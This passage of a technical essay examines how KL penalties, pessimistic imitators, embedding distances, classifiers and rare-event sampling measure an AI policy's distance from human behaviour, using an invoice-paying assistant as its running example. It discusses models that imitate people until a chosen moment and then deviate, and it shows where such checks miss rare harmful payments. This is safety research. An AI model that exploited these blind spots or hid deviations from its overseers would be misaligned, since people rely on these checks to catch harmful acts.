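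The teacher repeatedly said nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." A policy that always behaved this way could be within 10 nats of people if one human conversation in 22,000 went like this, since e¹⁰ is about 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations collected for training does. They therefore guess that the teacher was more than 10 nats from people, the source of the training data, although it was at most 10 nats from the model.

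The guess is reasonable, but the figure of 22,000 applies only to a teacher that is always silent. If the teacher fell silent in half of its conversations, 10 nats would be consistent with a human frequency of silence as low as one in two billion. This matters because the 10-nat teacher had only moderate success. The comparison also relies on a judgment of what is plausible rather than a count. Mixtral's training text may include blank forms and broken transcripts, where a speaker's name with nothing after it is less strange than a silent teacher in a classroom. If so, the model may have learned its data correctly, but the data were a poor record of how teachers behave.

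### How much the theorem and the experiment establish

Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, and Mixtral isn't explicitly Bayesian. But Mixtral's training also reduces KL(data‖model), and some researchers argue that neural networks favor short programs in a similar way. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an optimizer can push an imitator into simple behavior with little KL divergence, but not that policies with nearly the most reward are simple in general. Silence was probably the best strategy for this reward, but that isn't why it was simple. The experiment also didn't include a policy that waits for an unprecedented event.

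The evidence comes from one task with one opening transcript. There were seven training runs, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it hadn't learned to earn nearly as much reward as the others.

The theorem is also less alarming once its bound is worked out in numbers. A budget of 20 nats corresponds to 29 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary program text, and a search for high-reward actions would need much more. If the whole instruction took 100 characters, or 800 bits, the bound would be 555 nats, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a budget of 20 nats is unsafe. A per-token limit is more worrying, because the total budget grows with the length of the run while the bound on the nats needed to switch stays the same. At 0.01 nats per token, the total budget reaches 555 nats after 55,500 tokens.

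The danger comes from optimizing against the imitator rather than from imitation itself. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator with no reward to pursue would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be imitating people very poorly. Similarly, an invoice assistant that only copies the staff would rarely act on a small error in its probabilities, while an optimizer may search for the errors that raise its score.

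### Reference models that are too confident

The ideal imitator is uncertain in unfamiliar situations, but real reference models can be overconfident there. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots that learn from a small number of expert demonstrations. Their reference model was a neural network that predicts a bell curve over possible movements. The curve should widen in situations far from any demonstration, where the network has little data. Instead, it became extremely narrow, so the network predicted the expert's movements with near certainty.

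For two bell curves with means μ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ and σ₀, where the subscript marks the reference, the divergence is:

KL(policy‖reference) = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − ½

If the policy and the reference both have a standard deviation of 1 and their means differ by 1, the divergence is 0.5 nats. If the reference's standard deviation shrinks to 0.01 and nothing else changes, the divergence rises to about 10,000 nats. The policy might be doing what the expert would have done, but the penalty pulls it toward the network's poor guess. Rudner and colleagues found that this made training slow and unstable and led to worse policies.

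Setting a minimum width for the curve stops the divergence from exploding, but the penalty still pulls the policy toward a bad guess. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Policies trained with this reference did much better than earlier methods on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

Where demonstrations are scarce, a measured divergence can therefore be too low or too high. Mixtral's probabilities made an odd teacher look close to its training data, while a narrow bell curve can make a sensible movement look thousands of nats away from the expert.

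### An imitator that uses the lowest estimate

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had designed for imitation without an optimizer. The imitator keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability, the person chooses the action.

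Suppose three models of the office staff are still plausible:

| | Pay same day | Wait | Pay an unapproved account | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 0% | – |
| Model B | 50% | 49% | 1% | – |
| Model C | 35% | 65% | 0% | – |
| Average of the three | 41.7% | 58% | 0.3% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 35% | 49% | 0% | 16% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would use an average like the one in the fourth row, weighted by each model's plausibility. An optimizer could then amplify the 0.3%. The pessimistic imitator gives the optimizer nothing to amplify, because two of the models assign the payment zero probability.

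This repairs the problem of direction. If one of the plausible models is correct, the lowest estimate for any action can't exceed the person's true probability. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so:

KL(policy‖people) ≤ KL(policy‖pessimistic imitator)

A policy that stays within 0.01 nats of the pessimistic imitator is then also within 0.01 nats of people, so the event bound in the previous section applies with the staff's rate of unapproved payments in place of the model's.

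The imitator ranks the models by their current weight and treats a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models. If the correct model started with weight w, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also proved that the imitator asks for help less and less often. The expected sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite, even over an unlimited future.

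A test of the method used an invented travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. The imitator started with about half a million models of the employee's choices and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it requested help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left in any run.

### What the event bound guarantees

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also proved a limit on events that are rare under the person. If a bad event has probability P over t steps when the person acts alone, then under the imitator its probability is at most

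t²s / [ln(t²s / 27P) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/P)^(1/3) / 3)]³

where s = |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³ and |A| is the number of possible actions. The bound covers cases in which the imitator never drops the correct model. An event that the person would never cause has probability zero under the imitator too. For other events the bound falls toward zero as P does, but only at about the rate of 1/(ln(1/P))³.

This bound is very weak, even in the easy case of two actions, two equally likely models and a single step. If α is 0.005, so that the chance of dropping the correct model is at most 1%, then s is 960 million. The bound is then below 100% only if P is less than about 10⁻⁴²⁸, so it is uninformative for a one-in-a-million payment.

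By definition, the imitator behaves much better than the theorem guarantees. While the correct model remains among the plausible ones, the imitator chooses an action by itself no more often than the person would. It asks with probability θ, and when it does, the person takes the action at the usual rate. The action is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the person acted alone. If the probabilities of asking add up to at most 0.1 over a whole task, an unapproved payment becomes at most about 1.1 times as likely. The theorem is so loose because it has to hold before anyone knows how often the imitator will ask.

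### Why the repair remains impractical

Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a large language model, which Cohen and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their proposal. The theory also requires the initial list of models to include the correct model of the person, which is unrealistic for actual people. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda leave the case of an approximately correct model to later research. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* gives bounds for a related setting that depend explicitly on how closely the learner's functions can represent the problem. Error in the learner's functions is different from error in a reference that models people inaccurately.

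Developers also have to choose α without knowing w. If α is too large, the imitator may drop the correct model, and if it is too small, the imitator keeps too many models and constantly asks for help. Small disagreements add up over a long task. If the lowest estimates sum to 99% at each of 1,000 tokens, a policy that never asks for help is at least 10 nats from the imitator, even if it changes nothing else.

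Michael Cohen (2021) presented the method on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and the main dispute there was over the number of questions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a hard case with N decisions and N models of the person, only one of them correct. At one unknown decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single wrong model predicts something other than the safe action. The imitator can't tell which decision is the dangerous one, so it has to ask every time. If each model starts with the same weight w, the number of questions is 1/w.

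Cohen agreed that the method could do no better in this case but considered the case far-fetched, because most wrong models would mispredict ordinary behavior and quickly lose their weight. Christiano was more worried about harmful models that imitate the person perfectly until a chosen moment. If the correct model takes 100 more bits to describe than such a model, there could be about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, harmful models with more weight than the correct one. Cohen expected the correct model to have the shorter description, because a harmful model has to compute what the person would do and also when to deviate. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, since a short program can generate a longer one.

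The researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a version that needs fewer questions when the person always acts the same way in the same situation. In the full text of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the number of questions is roughly ln(1/ε) + ε/δ, where ε is the most initial weight that harmful models could have and δ is the least that the correct model could have. Christiano accepted that this solved the problem for such people, but thought that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

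An approximation that needs less computation is to train several neural networks and use the lowest probability any of them gives. Evan Hubinger objected in the same discussion that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. If ten networks all give 1% to a payment no staff member would make, the lowest estimate is still 1%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that such a group of networks may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

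Later work on asking for help has tried to avoid Bayesian calculations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead assumes that a mentor's action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. It proves that even then, in the worst case, an algorithm must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior is also simple enough to learn in settings where no catastrophe is possible, the paper's algorithm becomes nearly as safe as the mentor, while the share of steps on which it asks falls toward zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn a high reward and can't restart after a mistake.

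For the invoice assistant, much depends on which requests count as similar. A forged request to change a supplier's bank details may differ from a genuine one by a single letter in the sender's address, so it would be dangerous to use the staff's answer to the genuine request as a guide to the forged one.

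## Behavioral and semantic distance

A reference model can be wrong about people, so some measures leave it out. A developer can compare a few thousand of the assistant's tasks directly with a few thousand of the staff's, without knowing either side's probabilities. But two long texts are almost never identical, so the developer has to decide which texts count as similar, and the result depends heavily on that decision.

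### Comparing texts by their embeddings

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, proposed a comparison with five steps:

1. Collect human texts and the model's texts, usually continuations of the same openings.
2. Turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a language model (here GPT-2 Large). Texts with similar wording and subject matter tend to get similar numbers.
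3. Sort all the embeddings together into 500 clusters.
4. Record the share of the human texts in each cluster, P, and the share of the model's texts, Q.
5. Compare P with Q.

For the last step, a plain KL divergence is infinite if one side has texts in a cluster where the other has none. The method instead compares each side with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and computes two numbers:

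x = e^(−5·KL(Q‖R)) and y = e^(−5·KL(P‖R))

A low x means the model writes things people rarely write, and a low y means it fails to write things people do write. As λ runs from 0 to 1, the points (x, y) trace a curve. The MAUVE score is the area under this curve, which is 1 if P and Q are identical and near 0 if they barely overlap.

Text from the largest GPT-2 model had a MAUVE score of 0.02 when the model always chose the most likely token, which makes it repeat itself. The score was 0.88 when the model sampled from all tokens and 0.94 when it sampled only from the more likely ones. Pillutla and colleagues also had 214 crowd workers compare texts from eight combinations of model size and sampling method. The workers' ranking of how human the texts seemed had a 0.95 correlation with the MAUVE ranking.

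If the clusters separated the invoice assistant's tasks exactly by what was done with the payment, the shift to same-day payment would score about 0.57. The thousandfold rise in unapproved payments would score above 0.999, which looks like a perfect match. Real clusters would not separate the tasks so neatly. With 5,000 texts from each side, a cluster holds 20 texts on average, and the five or so tasks with an unapproved payment would probably end up among ordinary payments to similar suppliers.

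A *kernel two-sample test* compares the two collections of texts without clustering them. A kernel is a formula that gives the similarity of any two texts, say from 0 to 1, often based on the distance between their embeddings. The squared distance between the collections is the average similarity of two human texts, plus the average similarity of two model texts, minus twice the average similarity of a human text and a model text. If both collections come from the same source, the three averages agree and the distance is zero. With a kernel that ranges from 0 to 1, the distance can't exceed twice the total variation, so the rise in unapproved payments can add at most 0.002, while chance differences between two samples of 5,000 texts can produce a distance of about 0.02.

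### Training a classifier to tell them apart

Instead of choosing a notion of similarity in advance, a developer can train a classifier to guess who produced each text. If people and the policy are equally likely to have produced it, the best possible accuracy is:

½ + ½ · TV(policy, people)

The best possible classifier would detect the assistant's shift to same-day payment from a single task with 73.5% accuracy. Its accuracy for the rise in unapproved payments would be 50.05%, barely better than chance.

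A classifier may miss differences that a better one would find, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested ordinary chat models as classifiers, judging one text at a time, on 860 documents that included human ideas written up by AI and AI ideas written up by people. GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. If half the prose is human, these accuracies imply total variation distances of at least 0.10, 0.50 and 0.88. The documents were the same each time, so the increase came from better classifiers, and a policy's measured distance from human behavior can rise in the same way without the policy changing.

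Classifiers also mistake human text for machine-written text. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a detector misclassified 76.3% of the human texts in its sample. By contrast, one of the chat models in *Frontier models need only one text* flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles, although the articles' human labels came only from Pangram, a commercial detector.

### How tuned models differ from people

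Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the training that turns a base language model into an assistant moves its writing away from human writing. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave models the same human-written openings before and after this training. The base models wrote continuations closer to the human originals. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 9.2% of the base models' texts and 98.5% of the tuned models' texts. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 2.9% and 84.5%, respectively.

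These rates also give a lower bound on the KL divergence. The event bound applies to the event "Pangram flags this text", and a rise from 9.2% to 98.5% requires a divergence of at least 2.3 nats per text on average. For a 500-token text, that is less than 0.005 nats per token. A per-token KL that looks negligible can therefore accompany a change of style that a detector recognizes almost every time.

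Other studies measured particular features:

- *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarizes a comparison of 66 grammatical features. Tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people. They used nominalizations, such as "payment" in place of "pay", 1.5 to 2 times as often.
- *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared the replies of sixteen models with human replies to the same message. All sixteen stayed closer than people did to the words and meaning of that message. In all eight pairs of a base model and its tuned version, the tuned one stayed closer in meaning.
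- *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) placed English texts on six scales of style. A base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts.
- Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, found that ChatGPT changed its style between encyclopedia entries and college essays but still favored nouns over verbs more than people did.

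A single feature can be misleading. In a small test in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in about 8,000 words before tuning and none in about 9,000 words afterwards, although many readers take frequent dashes as a sign of AI. Asking a model to sound human doesn't reliably bring text closer to human writing. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, human texts scored 0.57 on a measure of verb variety, and machine texts scored 0.76. When another model rewrote the machine texts to sound more human, the score rose to 0.92.

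These differences matter little to a company that wants its invoices paid, but they show how easily style alone can produce a large measured distance.

### Rewarding an agent for passing as human

A classifier can also provide the reward. Paul Christiano described such a scheme in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an essay hosted on Arbital. A person and an AI agent do the same task, and a second AI system, the evaluator, guesses which of them did it. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the evaluator guesses wrong and −1 if it guesses right. Most of the time the agent just acts, and the person only occasionally does the task for comparison, without seeing what the agent proposed.

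Christiano argues that this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely, because the agent is never rewarded for any effect on the world. A person is also very unlikely to do something catastrophic, so a catastrophic action would distinguish the agent from a human. The argument assumes that the evaluator can recognize such an action. For the invoice assistant, the evaluator would have to know that a particular account was unapproved. Even then, the incentive to avoid a rare harm would be small. An assistant that could be distinguished from a human only by making unapproved payments in one task in a thousand would lose about 0.001 in average payoff, which training might not detect among much larger random variations.

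When an agent can't do what the person does, KL divergence and classifier accuracy can also rate an agent that always fails as closer to the person than one that succeeds more slowly. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail exactly as the person does. If the robot always fails, KL(robot‖person) is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, and a perfect classifier is right 97.5% of the time. If the robot always succeeds slowly, the KL divergence is infinite and the classifier is always right.

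Christiano's remedy is to have the person try to complete the task in a way that the evaluator will mistake for the robot's, for instance by stacking slowly. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a similar example from a video game. If people sometimes collect a star and the agent can't learn to, the evaluator may learn that whoever collects a star is human. The agent then wastes time chasing stars and scores few points. The person can look at what the evaluator has learned and stop collecting stars, and the evaluator then has to find another difference. The essay adds that the evaluator should train against all the agent's past strategies, because otherwise the two can keep cycling through the same strategies.

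For the invoice assistant, the staff would have to change how they work to be easier to imitate. The human reference would then no longer show how they normally work.

### Letting near-synonyms count as close

KL divergence treats any two different tokens as equally unrelated. Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, illustrate this with a picture of a small cat. If the reference model answers "cat", changing the answer to "kitten" should count as a smaller change than changing it to "table", but KL divergence doesn't reflect that difference.

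Optimal transport can. Think of the reference probabilities as piles of sand, one for each token. The transport distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, is the least total work needed to rearrange them into the improved policy's piles:

W(π, ρ) = min Σ (amount moved from b to a) · c(a, b)

Here c(a, b) is the cost of turning token b into token a. If this cost is 0.1 for turning "cat" into "kitten" and 1 for turning "cat" into "table", then a policy that switches entirely from "cat" to "kitten" has moved a distance of 0.1, and one that switches entirely to "table" has moved a distance of 1.

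Na and colleagues take the cost from the reference model's own token embeddings. An exact calculation over the whole vocabulary would be too slow, so they add a term that makes the problem easier, keep only each policy's 128 most likely tokens and the chosen token, and pool the remaining tokens. They then subtract the resulting penalty for each token from the reward, as with KL. Each training step takes only 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty.

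In tests of a 2-billion-parameter model trained to summarize posts and hold conversations, GPT-4 preferred the summaries from transport-regularized training to those from KL-regularized training 61% of the time, and the dialogue answers 62% of the time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate for summaries fell to 53%. The samples were small, with 50 prompts repeated five times. The method is also sensitive to its settings. Halving the number of steps in the transport calculation cut the summary win rate to 33%.

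The transport penalty largely agreed with the KL penalty, with a correlation of 0.92 during training, but it was more lenient. Na and colleagues consider it an advantage that the transport distance stays finite when the policy does something the reference never does, because this makes training more stable. But it also removes the one firm protection that a KL budget gives against new and harmful acts, and a test of average quality doesn't measure that loss. The swaps between base and improved models also showed that similar tokens can lead to different reasoning later, which a distance computed token by token doesn't include.

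### A greeting and an account number

Suppose the staff begin 99% of their emails with "Hello" and 1% with "Hi", and the improved assistant does the reverse. No supplier would mind, but the KL divergence is 4.5 nats. A KL budget large enough to allow the new greeting would also allow unapproved payments in 37% of tasks.

Now suppose the assistant changes one digit of a supplier's account number, so the money goes to somebody else. The rest of the text is the same, so its embedding barely moves. A token-level transport distance has the same weakness, because digits appear in similar contexts and probably have similar embeddings. The table assumes that the reference model makes this change in one task in a million.

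| Change in the assistant | KL divergence | Distance between embeddings | Effect on payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi" in place of "Hello" in nearly all emails | 4.5 nats | Small | None |
| One wrong digit in every task | 13.8 nats | Close to zero | Every payment goes astray |
| One wrong digit in one task in a thousand | 0.006 nats | Close to zero | One payment in a thousand goes astray |

An embedding distance therefore avoids the false alarm in the first row, but it misses the case in the second row, which KL would have caught. Both measures miss the case in the third row.

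A better embedding would not fully solve this. General-purpose embeddings are useful because they ignore small details, and in most texts a one-digit difference is a small detail. The developer could train an embedding that is sensitive to account numbers, but would first have to realize that they matter.

### How often chess models match human moves

Games are good for testing measures of human likeness because millions of human moves are on record and anyone can check how strong a player is. The Maia chess models learn to predict the move a person of a given rating would make. The usual measure is move matching, the share of positions in which the model's most likely move is the one the person played.

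*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares the main models on 884,049 positions from fast online games. The test leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which are easy to memorize, and positions where a player is short of time.

| Model | Year | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 2020 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 2025 | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

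Some of the recent progress comes from giving models more of the information the player had. *Otter* (2026) uses the clock and the earlier moves, and matches 55.2% of moves on its own test positions. A version given only the current position matched 47.6%.

The ceiling on move-matching accuracy is well below 100%, because people in the same position make different moves. Move matching can also favor a policy that is less like people. Suppose people play one move 60% of the time and another 40%. A model that always plays the first move matches them 60% of the time, while a perfect imitator, which varies its moves as people do, matches them only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that tuning Maia-2 on the games of individual players raised its average accuracy by only 0.5%, so the measure is also a weak guide to personal style.

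A model may also stop behaving like people in positions that people would not have reached. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) paired Maia with a much stronger engine, Leela, and picked at random between their suggestions at each move. Maia's suggestions still showed most of the human habits that the researchers looked for, but the human reluctance to move pieces backwards was no stronger in Maia than in Leela.

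### Playing better while staying close to people

It would be natural to expect that any improvement in strength makes a player less human. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found a range in which this isn't so. Their method starts from a model of human play and then looks ahead, trying out continuations and favoring moves that lead to good positions. The usual KL penalty, with strength λ and the human model as the reference, limits how much the search can change. In its simplest form, the policy maximizes:

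expected reward − λ · KL(policy‖human model)

The chess and Go experiments used an existing search method that has approximately this effect, although with the arguments of the KL divergence swapped. One setting controls how much weight the search gives to the human model. The table shows how often the search chose the human move, for chess players rated about 1900 and for Go professionals.

| Weight of the human model | Chess | Go |
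|---|---|---|
| Human model alone | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 57.1% |

Most of these settings predicted people better than the human model did and also beat it in play. Some won more than 90% of their games against it while predicting people better. The lowest weight was the only one at which the search predicted people worse than the model it started from.

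The human model was weaker than the people it imitated. People look a few moves ahead, and a network that picks a move without search does this poorly. Adding search moved the policy away from the human model and closer to how people play. KL divergence from the model would count all of that movement as departure from human behavior.

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, found the same thing with a newer model. Matilda takes Maia-3's sixteen most likely moves, has the chess engine Stockfish evaluate them, and uses a small network to adjust their probabilities. Among players rated above 3000, this raised the rate of matching human moves in fast games from 60.1% to 66.1%. The benefit was largest where Maia-3's first choice had a tactical flaw and the person avoided it. For players rated below 2800, the improvement was tiny. Carlson first had to clean the human reference data, because between 76% and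 98% of the raw data above 3000 came from engine accounts or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules.

For Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete and cooperate, Jacob and colleagues developed piKL-Hedge, an algorithm that uses the formula above directly. With λ at 0.1, it predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction. Two agents trained mostly by playing against themselves predicted only 29% and 38% of human moves.

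These are all averages over ordinary positions. They show that a policy can become stronger and more human at the same time, up to a point, but they don't rule out a strange move in one game out of a thousand.

### Move 37

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made the best-known departure from human play with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators first took the move for a mistake, but it turned out to be decisive. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the chance that a person would have played it was 1 in 10,000. A policy that plays such a move with certainty has a KL divergence from human play of ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats, at that move. If it matches the human move distribution on the other 99 moves of a 100-move game, the average is 0.09 nats per move.

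The estimate comes from a model rather than a count of human games. On Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo, attributes it to the program's own calculations. AlphaGo's network, trained on 30 million expert moves, could predict the next expert move 57% of the time, according to Google's *AlphaGo*. That accuracy is good evidence that the network's estimates are reliable for common moves, but it gives little reason to trust the network to distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000.

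Two games later, Lee Sedol won with a move that had the same estimated probability, so a rule against moves this unlikely would also have excluded the human champion's most famous move. The figure of 9.2 nats does not depend on whether the move is good, and a beginner's blunder with the same probability would receive the same figure.

### Measuring strategies or consequences

Another option is to sort whole tasks into categories that matter and compare how often each occurs. A change in wording then affects the distance only if it moves a task into another category. As with any merging of trajectories, the KL divergence between the category distributions can't exceed the trajectory KL.

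In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) grouped solutions into strategies to explain why models trained on mathematics problems sometimes improve for a while and then collapse. Two solutions belong to the same strategy if a training step that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both respond alike to steps based on other solutions. To check whether these groups would make sense to a reader, they had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, label the method used in each solution. Solutions with the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions with different methods.

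Under certain conditions, this kind of training provably concentrates nearly all the probability on one strategy, and a KL penalty of fixed strength can't always prevent it. For example, suppose a problem has four equally likely methods, and one scores 5β higher than the others, where β is the penalty strength. The ideal policy multiplies that method's weight by e⁵, or about 148, and so uses it 98% of the time. Even if the other three disappear completely, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions over methods is only ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. A budget of 10 nats per answer would not prevent the model from losing three of its four methods.

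In the paper's experiments, penalties based on KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence did not prevent the collapse. The paper's alternative, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with four different methods for each problem. It measures how much more probable each method's correct solutions have become since training began and penalizes unequal gains. The penalty is a KL divergence with the uniform distribution as its first argument, so it grows without limit if one method falls far behind. On the 2026 AIME, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with ordinary training, with or without a KL penalty. Using the four prompts without the balancing penalty also gave 43.3%.

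These strategies describe how the model changed during training, not how it differs from people. The balancing penalty also protects every method on the list equally. This is sensible for ways to solve a mathematics problem, but it would also protect "pay whichever account the email names" if that were on the invoice assistant's list.

For payments, it makes more sense to define the categories by consequences, using the bank's records instead of the assistant's text. Each task could count as an approved payment on the same day, an approved payment after a delay, a payment to an unapproved account, or no payment. The new greeting then has a distance of zero, and the altered digit puts a task in the third category. A thousandfold rise in that category still barely changes the KL divergence, but it greatly changes the likelihood ratio. To compute either measure, the company has to find out how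 often such rare payments happen.

A person also has to choose the categories, since neither an embedding nor a training algorithm can do this for the company. That person needs to know how payments go wrong, so an accountant or a fraud investigator is probably better suited than a machine learning engineer. The optimizer can change the mix of behaviors within a category without a distance penalty. For example, an assistant that pays the same invoice twice, both times to the approved account, stays in the category of approved payments unless someone gave duplicates their own category before training began.

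## Estimating how often rare events happen

A company that worries mainly about unapproved payments can ignore other differences and compare how often the improved assistant and the staff make them. A thousandfold rise in such payments is then obvious, although it barely affects the KL divergence. But measuring an event this rare can take an enormous number of tasks.

### The event, the tasks and the judge

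The company first has to define the event. "A payment to an account that nobody had approved when the money left" is precise enough to count, but "a bad payment" isn't. It also needs a distribution of tasks, such as a random sample of last year's invoices, and a judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether the event happened. The rate is then:

rate = mean over tasks of the probability that the policy causes the event in that task

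Very different policies can produce a rare event at the same rate. One assistant might have a one-in-a-million chance of paying an unapproved account on every task. Another might pay one only when an email impersonates the chief executive, which happens in one task out of 100,000, and then only one time in ten. Both have an overall rate of one in a million. A tester who ran the same ordinary invoice repeatedly would eventually catch the first assistant but never the second.

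### Three million clean tasks

If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tasks contain no event is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n tasks without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant makes unapproved payments in at most one task in a million, the company needs about three million tasks without an unapproved payment. At 1,000 tokens per task, that is three billion tokens.

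Even a good assistant may fail this test. If its true rate is exactly one event in a million tasks, it has a 5% chance of getting through three million tasks without an event. An assistant that is ten times safer has a 74% chance.

Estimating the rate precisely takes more tasks than bounding it. With n tasks and an event probability of p, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 events, or 100 million tasks at one event per million. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a one-in-a-billion event requires about 10¹¹ runs.

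Small samples can also make a model look much safer than it is. Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

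### Sampling where the event is common

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of tasks by running a different model, s, in which the event is more common. Each event then counts for less, in proportion to how much likelier s made it:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) · π(xᵢ)/s(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from s

Here xᵢ is a complete task, h is 1 if the judge finds the event and 0 otherwise, and π is the improved policy. The ratio π(xᵢ)/s(xᵢ) is the task's weight.

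Suppose the assistant makes an unapproved payment in one task in a million, and the sampling model does so in one task in ten. If the sampling model raises the probability of every such task by the same factor, each of these tasks has a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. A run of 500 tasks with the sampling model should contain about 50 unapproved payments. The estimate is 50 × 0.00001/500, or one in a million, with a relative standard error of 13%. Plain sampling would need about 56 million tasks for the same precision.

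The calculation requires the probability of each sampled task under both models. A developer can compute these probabilities, but an outside tester who sees only the assistant's answers usually can't.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often each model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They checked the estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request and got similar results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also tested it on flattery and invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, with the largest advantage where the behavior was rarest.

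One in 10,000 is also about the lowest rate this check can test. At that rate, 10,000 plain samples contain one event on average, so the reference figure is very uncertain. The comparison also left out requests for which the plain samples contained no harmful answer. Some estimates are far lower, including one of five in a trillion, but no sample of this size could confirm them.

### When the sampling model misses a route

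An event can happen in several ways, and the sampling model may make only some of them common. Suppose half of the assistant's unapproved payments follow a forged email and half follow a typing error, but the sampling model has learned only to fall for forged emails:

| Route to an unapproved payment | Rate under the assistant | Rate under the sampling model | Weight | Expected number in 500 tasks |
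|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged email | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 10 | 0.000005 | 50 |
| Typing error | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 10 million | 5 | 0.00005 |

Nearly every run of 500 tasks will contain only forged emails and give an estimate of one in two million, half the true rate. About one run in 20,000 will contain a typing error, and that single task will raise the estimate to about 1%, 10,000 times too high. The method is still right on average, but almost every estimate is wrong. If the sampling model never makes typing errors, the average is also too low.

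A formula from Yang and colleagues shows how much this matters:

(relative standard error)² = [(1 − r) + χ²] / (r · n)

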